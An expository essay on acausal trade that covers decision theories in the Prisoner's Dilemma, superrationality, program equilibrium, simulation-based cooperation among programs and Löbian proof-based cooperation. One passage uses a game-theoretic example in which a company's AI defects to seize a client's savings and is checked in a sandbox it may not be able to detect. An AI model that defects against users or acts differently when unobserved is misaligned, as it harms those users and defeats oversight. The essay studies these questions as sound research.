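# Reasoning about Distant Agents versus Simulating Them in Acausal Interaction

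## Agents that can never make contact

Acausal trade is a hypothetical form of cooperation between agents that can never exchange a signal. Each agent works out what the other wants and is likely to choose, then does something the other values because it expects the other to do the same. The idea belongs to decision theory, which studies how an agent ought to choose, and to game theory, which studies choices whose results also depend on what other agents choose. Philosophers disagree about whether such cooperation makes sense, and their disagreement stems from an older one about what it means for one choice to depend on another.

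Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has proved theorems about programs that reason about one another, retells the usual example. Civilisation A cares about animal welfare, and civilisation B cares about beautiful paperclips. No message or probe can ever pass between them, but A can make paperclips and B can give animals happy lives. If each does some of what the other wants, each gets something it values in a place it cannot reach. Critch grants that A and B may have something to offer each other, but he rejects the usual account of how they would reach their bargain, in which each simulates the other. He also thinks that norms shared by many civilisations matter more than bargains between two.

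The example assumes that A cares about animals it will never see. People similarly care about suffering in countries they will never visit, and even about suffering that ended centuries ago. The example also assumes that B exists. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) starts from the premise that the universe is probably very large or infinite, with vast numbers of civilisations in regions that have no causal contact. Some of those civilisations would have different goals, and all of them might gain if each pursued a mixture of everyone's goals in its own region. The logic of the trade can be studied without settling whether this cosmological premise is true.

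Two agents are *distant* if neither can send a signal to the other or physically influence it. *Acausal interaction* occurs when two distant agents each take into account what the other would choose when making their own choice. *Acausal trade* is acausal interaction in which each agent does something the other values because it expects the other to do likewise. Distant agents might also interact acausally without trading, for example by settling on the same convention because each expects the other to pick it.

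Acausal trade is harder to justify than a deal that nobody checks, because an unchecked deal can still involve a causal link between the parties. Suppose a sponsor promises to match every gift a charity receives. A donor gives fifty dollars and never learns whether the sponsor paid. Her gift still affects what he does, because it appears in the charity's books and he reads them to decide how much to pay. Ordinary reasoning about consequences is therefore enough to justify the gift. A and B have no causal link in either direction. B will never find out whether A made any paperclips, and A can reasonably ask why it should bother, since its choice has no causal effect on whether B's animals are happy.

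Any answer has to show that B's choice depends on A's without being caused by it. From here on, *dependence* means the degree to which a distant agent's choice would differ if one's own choice differed, whatever explains the link. Decision theorists have mostly argued about dependence in a much smaller setting.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, gives a version with small sums of money. Two people who cannot communicate each send in one word, "cooperate" or "defect", and receive these payments in dollars, with player 1's payment first:

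| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets $5 by defecting and $3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting earns player 1 more in either case, so it *dominates* cooperating. The same holds for player 2, so both defect and get $1 each when they could have had $3. A player who cooperates gives up $1 or $2 and gains the other player $3 or $4. The two civilisations face a game with this structure if A values B's happy animals more than what A gives up to make paperclips, and likewise for B.

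The payments in the table are supposed to include everything the players care about, and the players meet only once, so neither can punish or reward the other later. Because the words "cooperate" and "defect" sound like virtue and vice, *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) guards against moral associations by making its two players psychopathic embezzlers who are certain they will never face the same situation again. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this one-shot game, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

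The other player can also be an exact copy instead of a stranger. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a deterministic AI program, which always gives the same output for the same inputs. Someone copies the program and moves the copy so far away that light could not carry news of either program's choice to the other in time. The two programs are in identical rooms, down to the whiteboard and markers, and each cares only about getting money for itself. Carlsmith uses larger sums (send the other a million dollars, or keep a thousand), but the payoffs in the table above are sufficient here.

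The two programs have no causal contact, but they cannot act differently. If the original writes a sentence on its whiteboard, the copy writes the same sentence on its own. If the original defects, so does the copy. Only two of the four cells in the table can therefore occur, the ones in which both programs act alike.

### What the decision theories recommend

*Causal decision theory* tells an agent to choose the act whose effects are best. In practice the agent fixes the probability of everything its act cannot influence, then compares the acts. Let *p* be the probability that the copy cooperates. The original cannot affect the copy, so *p* is the same whichever act it considers:

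- cooperating is worth 3*p*
- defecting is worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*

Defecting earns 1 + *p* more than cooperating, whatever *p* is. Cooperating would be good evidence that the copy also cooperates, but it would not cause the copy to do so, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls it "auspicious but not efficacious". Both programs follow this reasoning, so they defect and get $1 each.

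*Evidential decision theory* tells an agent to choose the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. The probabilities are now conditional on the act, so they can change from one act to the other. Let *q* be the probability that the copy does whatever the original does:

- cooperating is worth 3*q*
- defecting is worth 1*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*

For an exact copy, *q* is 1, and cooperating yields $3 while defecting yields $1. Cooperating still beats defecting with an inexact copy if *q* exceeds 5/7 (about 71 per cent), and with other payoffs the threshold can be much lower. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) sets a sure thousand dollars against a possible million and finds that the two theories disagree once the estimated reliability of the match exceeds 50.05 per cent. Lewis himself would defect however similar the players were, for the causal reason that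 defecting gains him an extra thousand dollars whether or not the other player has cooperated.

A third family of theories treats a choice as the output of an algorithm that may be running in more than one place. The best known is *functional decision theory*. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the agent and its twin to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. A functional decision theorist thinks of her own deliberation as such a calculation and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Her reasoning ends the same way in both rooms, so she gets $3 if it ends in "cooperate" and $1 if it ends in "defect". She therefore cooperates. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises the theory as choosing how you would like every instance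 of your decision function to behave.

Evidential and functional decision theory agree on the copy case but disagree about which correlations an agent should take into account. The standard test is the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition that makes people love smoking and separately gives them cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Plain evidential decision theory advises against smoking because choosing to smoke is evidence of having the lesion, though refined versions avoid this verdict. Causal and functional decision theory both advise a person who enjoys smoking to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, unlike a lesion, a twin or a competent predictor computes something about how the agent will decide.

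Suppose that A and B are both generous only because ungenerous species tend to wipe themselves out early. On the plain evidential view, A's generosity is still evidence that B is generous, which gives A a reason to be generous. On the functional view, it gives A no such reason unless the two civilisations also arrive at generosity by related reasoning.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that agents following functional decision theory stop cooperating with an opponent that does not share their decision function, such as an agent guided by causal decision theory. Partial similarity can still be enough for cooperation. The paper considers opponents whose decisions match the agent's 80 per cent of the time. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating with such an opponent is worth $2.40 and defecting is worth $1.80. It is much harder to say how an agent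 could arrive at a figure like 80 per cent for a stranger.

Carlsmith objects that causal decision theory makes an agent facing its copy calculate with probabilities it should not believe. With his larger stakes, if the program starts out 99 per cent confident that its copy will defect, causal decision theory values cooperation at 1 per cent of a million dollars, or $10,000. But a program that cooperates will receive the full million, and it can know this. When followers of causal decision theory end up poorer, its defenders usually reply that some situations reward irrationality. They say this most often about Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresees that the agent will leave a visible thousand behind. The reply has some force there, but much less in the copy case, where nobody is rewarding a way of thinking and there is only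 a second program doing the same calculation.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, causal decision theorists can also concede that a rational agent would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to leave the thousand dollars, while still holding that leaving it is irrational. This concession matters very little for distant agents. A disposition helps in Newcomb's problem because it causes a favourable prediction, but A's disposition cannot cause anything where B is.

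The algorithmic view also has a gap. The program in Carlsmith's story is deterministic, so if it defects, "if it had cooperated" describes something its code rules out. One reader of his essay objected that any conclusion follows from a premise like that. Functional decision theory has to say what would be true if a fixed mathematical function had a different output, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* acknowledges that this would require something like a formal theory of logical causality. Many people who have no such theory still seem to find the verdict in the copy case too obvious to give up.

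Many people find cooperation with an exact copy too plainly right to give up, even before they have a theory that explains why. Philosophers are less sure about Newcomb's problem, a related case. In a 2009 survey that Carlsmith cites, 31 per cent favoured taking both boxes, as causal decision theory advises, and 21 per cent favoured taking only the opaque box. Most of the rest were undecided or did not know the problem well enough to answer. The same dispute applies to acausal trade, because an agent that follows causal decision theory has no reason to trade with a distant agent, however well it can predict what that agent will do.

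### Superrationality

Hofstadter had argued for cooperation on similar grounds in his June 1983 column for *Scientific American*. His players only had to be rational and to know this about each other; they were not copies of one another. He argued that if reasoning alone determines what to do, everyone will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Rational players will therefore all cooperate or all defect, and each of them prefers universal cooperation. Choosing at random does not help, because if both players cooperate with probability *p*, each expects 1 + 3*p* − *p*² dollars, which rises until *p* reaches 1.

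Hofstadter called such players *superrational*. Besides being rational, each must rely on the others to be rational, rely on them to rely on everyone else to be rational, and so on.

He tested the argument on twenty friends. Each sent him a single choice, which he played against the other nineteen using the payoffs above. Everyone would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. The cooperators disappointed him too, because those whose reasons he reports had not followed his argument. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about the smaller sum, another friend did not want a magazine to record him as a defector, and a third flipped a coin.

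Twenty people are a small sample, and Hofstadter chose them himself. Still, the result is evidence against simply inferring "we will all choose alike" from "we are all clever". Hofstadter also saw that a slight doubt can spoil the agreement. In a game that his friend Bob Wolf invented, twenty people can each push a button for a guaranteed $100, or get $1,000 each if nobody pushes. A player who suspects that someone might waver realises that everyone else must suspect the same and decides to push, and cleverer players reach that decision faster.

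Superrational players must reason alike but can have different values. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) uses this to argue that we can cooperate with civilisations elsewhere in a large universe, because taking their values into account makes it more likely that they take ours into account. This is the same kind of deal as the paperclip bargain, except that it relies on Hofstadter's argument instead of a contract.

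### Simulation and abstract reasoning

All of this requires A to form some view of what B will do. *Simulation* means predicting an agent by running its program, or a close copy, and observing the output. In the pure case, which Lewis describes, the predictor makes a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the agent's predicament, and watches what it does. *Abstract reasoning* means predicting an agent from arguments, proofs or general models of it, without running it.

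Scott Buresh, one of Hofstadter's twenty friends, gives an everyday example of simulation. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators among the twenty. Hofstadter remarks that Buresh had in effect used his own brain to simulate other people's. The prediction was excellent, and Buresh used it to work out that defecting would pay him about three times as much, so he defected. He treated his own choice as independent of the others', and predicting other agents gives no reason to cooperate without some dependence between the choices.

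Critch illustrates abstract reasoning with a game of Go. Partway through, a player sees that a new opponent outclasses him and resigns to limit his losses. He has not worked out the opponent's remaining moves, and could hardly do so, since a player who could reproduce them would not be outclassed. A rough theory of how well each of them can think is enough for him to decide to resign.

Simulating an agent and reasoning about it can use the same medium. Lewis allows a replica to consist of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper, so long as it corresponds to the original in the right way. A page of symbols could be a simulation, if it steps through the agent's deliberation, or an argument about where that deliberation must end. The difference is clearer with computer programs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, describes programs that read each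 other's source code before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Some run the opponent's code and act on the result, which can lead to an endless regress if the opponent does the same. Others look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

Agents that can never make contact raise four questions. How does each method reach an answer when both agents try to predict each other? Which method takes less computation? Which is safer, both for the agent that uses it and for anyone who might exist inside the computation? And if distant agents can predict one another at all, would they agree on bargains between pairs, like the one over paperclips, or on the shared norms that Critch expects?

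## Predicting another agent by simulating it

Suppose A wants to cooperate with B if, and only if, B cooperates with A. The obvious program for A runs B's program and copies its output. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. But if B uses the same kind of program, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, which runs B's again, and so on. Each run needs the output of the next one before it can finish, so none of them ever returns an answer, however fast the computer is.

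The copying program does work if the players move in turn, as Oesterheld points out in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). If A submits it first and B knows this, B does best to submit a program that cooperates. A's program runs B's once and stops. Distant agents cannot take turns, because neither can find out what the other has already done. If both simulate, they need a way to stop the regress. The best-developed attempts to find one come from the part of game theory in which computer programs play on behalf of the people who wrote them.

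### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player writes a program instead of choosing an action. A computer gives every program the text of the others, runs them all and carries out the actions they return. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard. Tennenholtz introduced the term and proved the central theorem in *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

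Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With Hofstadter's payoffs, two players who both submit this program get $3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch. The program avoids a regress because it reads its opponent's text without running it.

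The same trick works in any game. A player's *threat point* is the most she can secure when everyone else tries to minimize her payoff, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is $1. Tennenholtz proves that a set of payoffs is attainable in a program equilibrium exactly when some choice of strategies produces it and nobody gets less than her threat point. Game theorists call such a result a *folk theorem*, after a similar one about repeated games. In the proof, every player submits the same text, which contains each player's part in the bargain and a punishment for each player who might depart from it. Anyone who submits a different text receives the punishment for her.

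The theorem allows lopsided bargains. In an example Oesterheld gave Filan, player 2 always cooperates while player 1 cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. With Hofstadter's payoffs, player 1 gets $3.80 and player 2 gets $1.80, which player 2 accepts because the alternative is $1. If player 1 cooperated only a third of the time, player 2 would get $1 and gain nothing from the bargain. So even players who can read each other's code have a wide range of bargains to choose from, and the theorem doesn't help them choose.

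Cooperation that depends on identical texts is also fragile. Two programs that follow the same rule will defect against each other if one has an extra space or words the rule differently, for example as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". People who can talk beforehand can agree on a file, but two civilisations that have never communicated would have to write, by luck, files that match character for character.

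Program games also differ from interactions between distant agents because the computer gives each program to the other. A player's choice of program therefore causally affects what her opponent does, so even a causal decision theorist can justify submitting Tennenholtz's program. Distant agents don't receive each other's programs. The theorems apply to them only if each agent already has an accurate model of the other, and A must still believe that its choice bears on what B's model of it contains. That belief is the subject of the dispute over dependence, which program equilibrium does not settle.

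### A program that stops at random

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) adds one step to the copying program. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, implements this program in five lines of Python.

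When two of these programs meet and ε is 0.05, player 1's program draws a random number and, one time in twenty, cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs player 2's program, which draws its own number and either cooperates immediately or runs player 1's program again. The chain ends when some run cooperates immediately. Each earlier run then copies the answer of the run it called, so player 1's program always ends up cooperating, and so does player 2's.

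Each run has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so a chain contains 1/ε = 20 runs on average, including the first. Each player's program runs its own chain, so a match takes 40 runs on average. About one chain in 170 is longer than 100 runs, but the probability that a chain never ends is zero.

If player 2 submits a program that always defects, the ε program cooperates with it 5 per cent of the time and otherwise observes a defection and copies it. Player 2 then expects 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = $1.20, compared with $3 for always cooperating. If player 2's program instead cooperates with probability *x*, the ε program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95*x*, and player 2 expects 1.2 + 2.75*x* − 0.95*x*² dollars. This amount increases with *x* up to *x* = 1, so defecting occasionally also earns less than always cooperating. For example, a player who defects one time in ten expects about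 $2.91.

A larger ε shortens the chains but weakens the deterrent against defection. With these payoffs, the equilibrium holds until ε reaches 1/3, when a chain averages only three runs. Above 1/3, a player can gain by defecting a little.

Oesterheld likens his program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The program's unconditional cooperation corresponds to the first round, and each simulation adds another. All the rounds but one happen inside the computation. He shows that other strategies for repeated two-player games can be converted into programs in the same way if they respond only to the opponent's last move, and that each program is exactly as exploitable as the original strategy.

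Unlike Tennenholtz's program, the ε program responds only to what the other program does, so differences in wording, such as extra spaces or rearranged conditions, don't matter. It can even handle a large neural network that nobody understands, because it only has to run the network. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also shows that the ε program cooperates with programs that search for a proof of their opponent's cooperation, and they cooperate with it. Agents that use different methods of prediction may therefore still cooperate.

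One drawback of the ε program is that it cooperates with anything that cooperates, including a program that always cooperates, so it gets $3 when it could have gotten $5 by defecting. Oesterheld told Filan that he was unsure how much this matters, since a competent strategist is unlikely to write a program that always cooperates. The problem is also hard to fix. To detect such an opponent, the ε program must find out what the opponent would do if the ε program defected. But a simulation has to run the opponent against some actual program, and Filan could see no natural way to specify "me, but defecting".

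### Three or more players

With two players, each run of the ε program starts at most one other. With three, a program has to simulate both opponents to copy the good behaviour of both. If ε is still 0.05, each run starts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 more on average, so the expected number of runs ten levels down is about 613. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prove that the probability of the process ever ending is at most ε/(1 − ε), which here is 1 in 19. Nearly all of that comes from the 1-in-20 chance that the first program stops before it simulates anybody. Setting ε at a half or more would guarantee an end, but each program would then act without simulating the others at least half the time.

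One simulation per run is sometimes enough even with three players. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives every player 1 point, while a defector keeps 2 points. Each program can pick one of the other two at random, simulate it and copy it. With ε at 0.05, a player who defects with probability *q* gains *q* points directly but loses about 1.8*q* because the other two defect more often. The programs don't need to identify who defected first, because a defection harms all the other players equally.

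This shortcut fails when a punishment has to target a particular player. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 can each give everybody 3 points or take 8 for themselves, and player 1 can only move 3 points from one of them to the other. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2 and observes a defection. Player 2 might be cheating, or it might be retaliating for a defection by player 3 that it found in its own simulation. Player 1 cannot tell from this one simulation which of them to fine.

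Cooper and colleagues avoid this by making all the simulations stop at the same point. They treat a randomising program as a deterministic one that reads a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and they give every program the same public list. If the first number is below ε, a program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the players, including itself, on copies of the list with one or more numbers removed from the front.

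Suppose the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.02. The program runs every program with the list that starts at 0.02, and they all act immediately. It also runs every program with the list that starts at 0.31, where each has a record of one earlier round. It then has a record of two simulated rounds and chooses its action for a third. No branch of the tree goes past 0.02, so the process ends.

The tree is still enormous because the same simulations recur in different branches. If the computer doesn't reuse results, the expected running time is infinite when ε is small, even though the process is certain to finish. But each round contains only one distinct simulation per player, so a computer that stores each result needs to run only 57 simulations on average for three players with ε at 0.05.

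Player 1 can see from the record of rounds who defected first, and so can fine the right player. More generally, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs. With a public list, the programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could jointly produce, as long as each player gets strictly more than her threat point. This covers almost all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs could sustain, without requiring the players' programs to have identical texts.

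They do need to coordinate on other things. The proof matches the program game to a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε, and the match is exact only if everyone uses the same ε and the same list. Oesterheld conceded to Filan that this is a disadvantage of the newer programs compared with his original one, though programs with slightly different values of ε will still halt. The programs must also guard against private randomness. If a simulated player uses its own random numbers, the others see a special symbol in place of its action and can punish it for that.

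The public list is a serious obstacle for distant agents. They would need a source of random numbers that all of them can read, and they would have to choose the same one without discussing it. The construction also requires that a program be unable to tell a full list from a shortened one, so having each agent compute the digits of π instead would not work. A program could recognise the opening digits, infer that this was the real run, and defect only there.

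### What simulation cannot do without shared randomness

Without a public list, each program can still feed its own random numbers to the players it simulates, and its simulations will still stop together. But the simulated players then act on numbers that the real players never see. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem this causes with a story about three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces.

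If all three pirates cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects gets 14 and leaves the cooperators with nothing, but only the first two defectors, in numerical order, get any gold. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers at the same time, everybody gets 9.

Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using a private random draw. Pirates 2 and 3 each catch this in simulation with probability at most 3/4, independently of each other. If each hires a lawyer whenever he catches a defection, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 expects 10.75 pieces. If they reply by defecting instead, he expects about 10.66. Either way he expects more than the 10 he gets under full cooperation, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

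Cooper and colleagues call a program *simulationist* if it uses the other programs only by running them, either against each other or against further simulationist programs. They prove that without shared randomness, no set of simulationist programs can keep all three pirates cooperating, under a mild condition that rules out punishing others by never halting. The proof assigns each program to a random round, depending on how deep its simulations go, and shows that the program can detect only deviations in earlier rounds. A pirate who defects only when his own round is late goes undetected often enough to profit.

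Tennenholtz's method of checking whether the programs' texts are identical would make the pirates keep their bargain, since his folk theorem covers this game. Simulation therefore tolerates differences in wording but can't enforce some bargains that a simple text comparison can.

How much it gives up depends on the game. In some games, each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. In these games, private randomness is enough to sustain any payoffs the players can produce by randomising independently, provided each gets more than her threat point. The game with the fines is of this type, and cooperation holds as long as ε is below a sixth. Nobody has yet worked out exactly which payoffs simulationist programs can reach in other games.

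### When only one player simulates

Simulation leads to a regress only when both agents simulate each other. Cooper and colleagues use this in a small trust game. Player 1 has $3, which she can keep or send to player 2. Money she sends doubles to $6, and player 2 either keeps it all or returns $4. Player 2 submits a program that plays fair without simulating anyone, so player 1's program can run it any number of times without causing a regress.

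A single check is not enough to deter greed. If player 2's program were greedy at random a quarter of the time, it would pass one check three times in four and earn $2.25 on average, more than the $2 it gets for always being fair. Player 1's program therefore runs player 2's program twice, on independent random numbers, and sends the money only if the result is fair both times. With two checks, any amount of greed lowers player 2's average earnings.

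Simulating another player takes resources, so a player who expects good behaviour may be tempted to skip it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this temptation with an example in which a company called Bobble offers to use an AI to manage Alice's savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble make $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. If Alice has no way to check the AI, she expects it to defect and declines the offer.

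Bobble then shares some of the AI's code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run it in a sandbox and learn what it will do. The AI either cannot tell whether it is in the sandbox or cannot act on that knowledge. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save her $7,000 by not checking, but if she stopped checking, Bobble would defect. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues find, Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time, while Alice checks five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. She makes $16,250 on average and Bobble makes $25,000, so both are better off than if she had walked away.

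When simulation is cheaper, Bobble defects less often, but Alice does not simulate more. How often she checks depends on Bobble's temptation to defect, which the programmer's price does not affect. If the check cost $1,000, Bobble would defect only 1 per cent of the time. At any price above $20,000, the equilibrium with trust no longer exists. Simulation makes trust possible here but does not guarantee it, because at every price there is a second equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without checking, as she would if she could not simulate.

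Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap simulation can benefit both players in a broad class of games like this one, where the only obstacle is that the simulator cannot trust the other side. In other games the effects are less welcome:

- In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator benefits.
- In some games only the simulated player benefits, because she can commit herself to a move that suits her and leave the simulator to adapt.
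- If cooperation depends on the simulated player's keeping something private, both can end up worse off.

Simulation also fails to secure cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulator who learns the other player's action makes the most profitable reply to it. In the trust game, that means trusting a cooperative Bobble, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it means defecting, so a simulator who finds B cooperating takes $5 instead of $3. Buresh did much the same to Hofstadter's other friends. The paperclip bargain can have the same structure, in which case simulating B gives A no reason to keep its side. A would have to be an agent that returns cooperation even when it could defect without consequence, as the ε program does by construction.

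B would also have to know that A simulates it and returns what it finds. In one-sided simulation, B cooperates because it expects A to check, and B cannot form that expectation by simulating A without restarting the regress. Bobble can tell Alice that the code is available, but a distant B would have to infer A's behavior in some other way.

### Opponents whose randomness nobody can predict

Alice learns exactly what Bobble's AI will do from her sandbox test. But if an agent chose by a physical random process that no copy of it could reproduce, a simulator could learn at most the probability of each action. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who could predict a robot's random number generator would win every round, but knowing only that the robot plays each move a third of the time would give them no advantage.

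*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) finds that this difference can eliminate the benefit of simulation. In its version of the trust game, Alice can lend Bob $100,000. If Bob's robot cooperates, they each make $20,000, and if it defects, Bob keeps the $100,000. Alice can analyse the robot for $2,000, but she learns only how likely it is to cooperate.

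Suppose Bob intends to submit a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, since Alice will hardly walk away over a 1 per cent risk. The same reasoning applies at 98 per cent and below. For Alice to recover the $2,000 she spends on analysing the robot, it must cooperate at least 85 per cent of the time. But once she has spent the money, she will lend at anything above 83.3 per cent. Bob can therefore go that low, where Alice's expected profit from lending is zero and she does not recover the $2,000. So she does not buy the analysis, and in the only equilibrium she walks away.

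The outcome improves if Alice can trust Bob to different degrees. Suppose she can also make a cautious loan, which earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000, all of which goes to Bob, if it defects. The robot cannot tell which kind of loan it has received. If it cooperates less than about 88.2 per cent of the time, a well-informed Alice switches to the cautious loan, and Bob earns much less. Bob therefore has a reason to lower the cooperation rate no further than 88.2 per cent. At that rate, Alice expects about $5,900 from a full loan, well above the cost of the analysis.

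Bob still cheats occasionally in this equilibrium. When the analysis costs $2,000, he submits a robot programmed to always defect in 8 per cent of cases. Alice analyses the robot about 30 per cent of the time and otherwise makes the cautious loan without analysing it. On average she makes about $3,400 and Bob makes about $17,200, whereas both would get nothing if she walked away.

The paper finds that this weaker kind of simulation can also help in games where the players need to coordinate as well as trust each other. It can do better than exact prediction when cooperation requires the simulated player to keep something private, because the simulator never learns the actual move. But it cannot help if the simulated player observes the simulator's move before choosing her own.

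There is unlikely to be a simple rule that sorts every game into one group or the other. The paper proves that deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players is *NP-hard*. A fast method that always worked would also solve a vast family of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing, for which nobody has found a fast method. Deciding whether simulation can raise the players' combined payoff, or one particular player's payoff, is also NP-hard. Small games like Alice's and Bob's are easy to work out by hand, but a civilisation with millions of options may be unable to tell in advance whether simulating a stranger is worthwhile.

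Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues note that these results apply equally if Alice predicts the robot by reading its code and reasoning about it instead of running it. The results require only that she gives up a fixed amount of utility and learns the probabilities of the robot's actions. A distant agent that randomises unpredictably would therefore pose the same problem for abstract reasoning as for simulation.

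## Predicting another agent by proof

A program can find out what another program does without running it. Suppose B's program does a long calculation that is certain to finish, and its last line is an instruction to cooperate whatever the result. A's program can ignore the calculation and prove from the last line that B cooperates. Two programs that search for proofs about each other can also both finish and cooperate, even though a proof about B then has to deal with B's search for a proof about A. They need no random stopping or shared list of random numbers to do this.

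### What a formal system can prove about itself

The programs search for proofs in a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and logicians code these strings as numbers, so statements of arithmetic can express claims about what a program does or whether a proof exists.

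Let □x mean "PA contains a proof of x", and let x → y mean "if x, then y". PA obeys three rules:

- *Necessitation*: if PA proves x, it also proves □x, because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic.
- *Distributivity*: PA proves □(x → y) → (□x → □y). If x → y and x both have proofs, so does y.
- *Internal necessitation*: PA proves □x → □□x. If x has a proof, then the statement that x has a proof also has one.

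PA cannot prove every instance of □x → x, "if x has a proof, then x is true", even though mathematicians trust PA to prove only truths. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, establishes that if PA proves □x → x, then PA proves x.

For example, let x be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □x → x means that PA never proves 0 = 1, or in other words, that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA could prove this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it causes most of the difficulties that come up later.

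### Two programs waiting for each other

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) apply Löb's theorem to a program they call FairBot. FairBot reads its opponent's code, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

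FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each proof seems to require that the other be found first.

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, using a version of FairBot with a limited search. After discussing it in small groups for five minutes, about 95 per cent guessed that the searches would fail and the programs would defect.

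Two FairBots do in fact cooperate with each other. Let x be the statement that both cooperate. If x has a proof, then each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □x → x, where □x means that x is provable in PA. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves x. Both searches succeed, and the players get $3 each. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft.

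This may look like a trick, since the theorem supplies a proof without showing what is in it. The proof avoids an endless chain by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let *s* be a sentence equivalent to "if *s* has a proof, then both FairBots cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Suppose *s* has a proof. By internal necessitation, □*s* has one too. Together, *s* and □*s* imply x, so x has a proof. PA therefore proves □*s* → □x.
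2. The programs' code gives □x → x. Combined with step 1, this gives □*s* → x.
3. But □*s* → x is just what *s* claims, so PA has now proved *s*.
4. Since *s* has a proof, PA proves □*s*, and x follows by step 2.

Critch and colleagues compare this to a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works if the patient believes in it. A patient who knows this and reasons by the rules of PA will come to believe in the cure and be cured.

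The argument that establishes cooperation between two FairBots has no counterpart for defection. Mutual defection might seem just as consistent with the code, since neither FairBot would then have a proof that the other cooperates, and both would have behaved as written. But FairBot's code acts only on proofs of cooperation. Getting from "there is a proof that both defect" to "both defect" therefore requires ruling out a proof that both cooperate. This requires PA to be consistent, which PA cannot prove.

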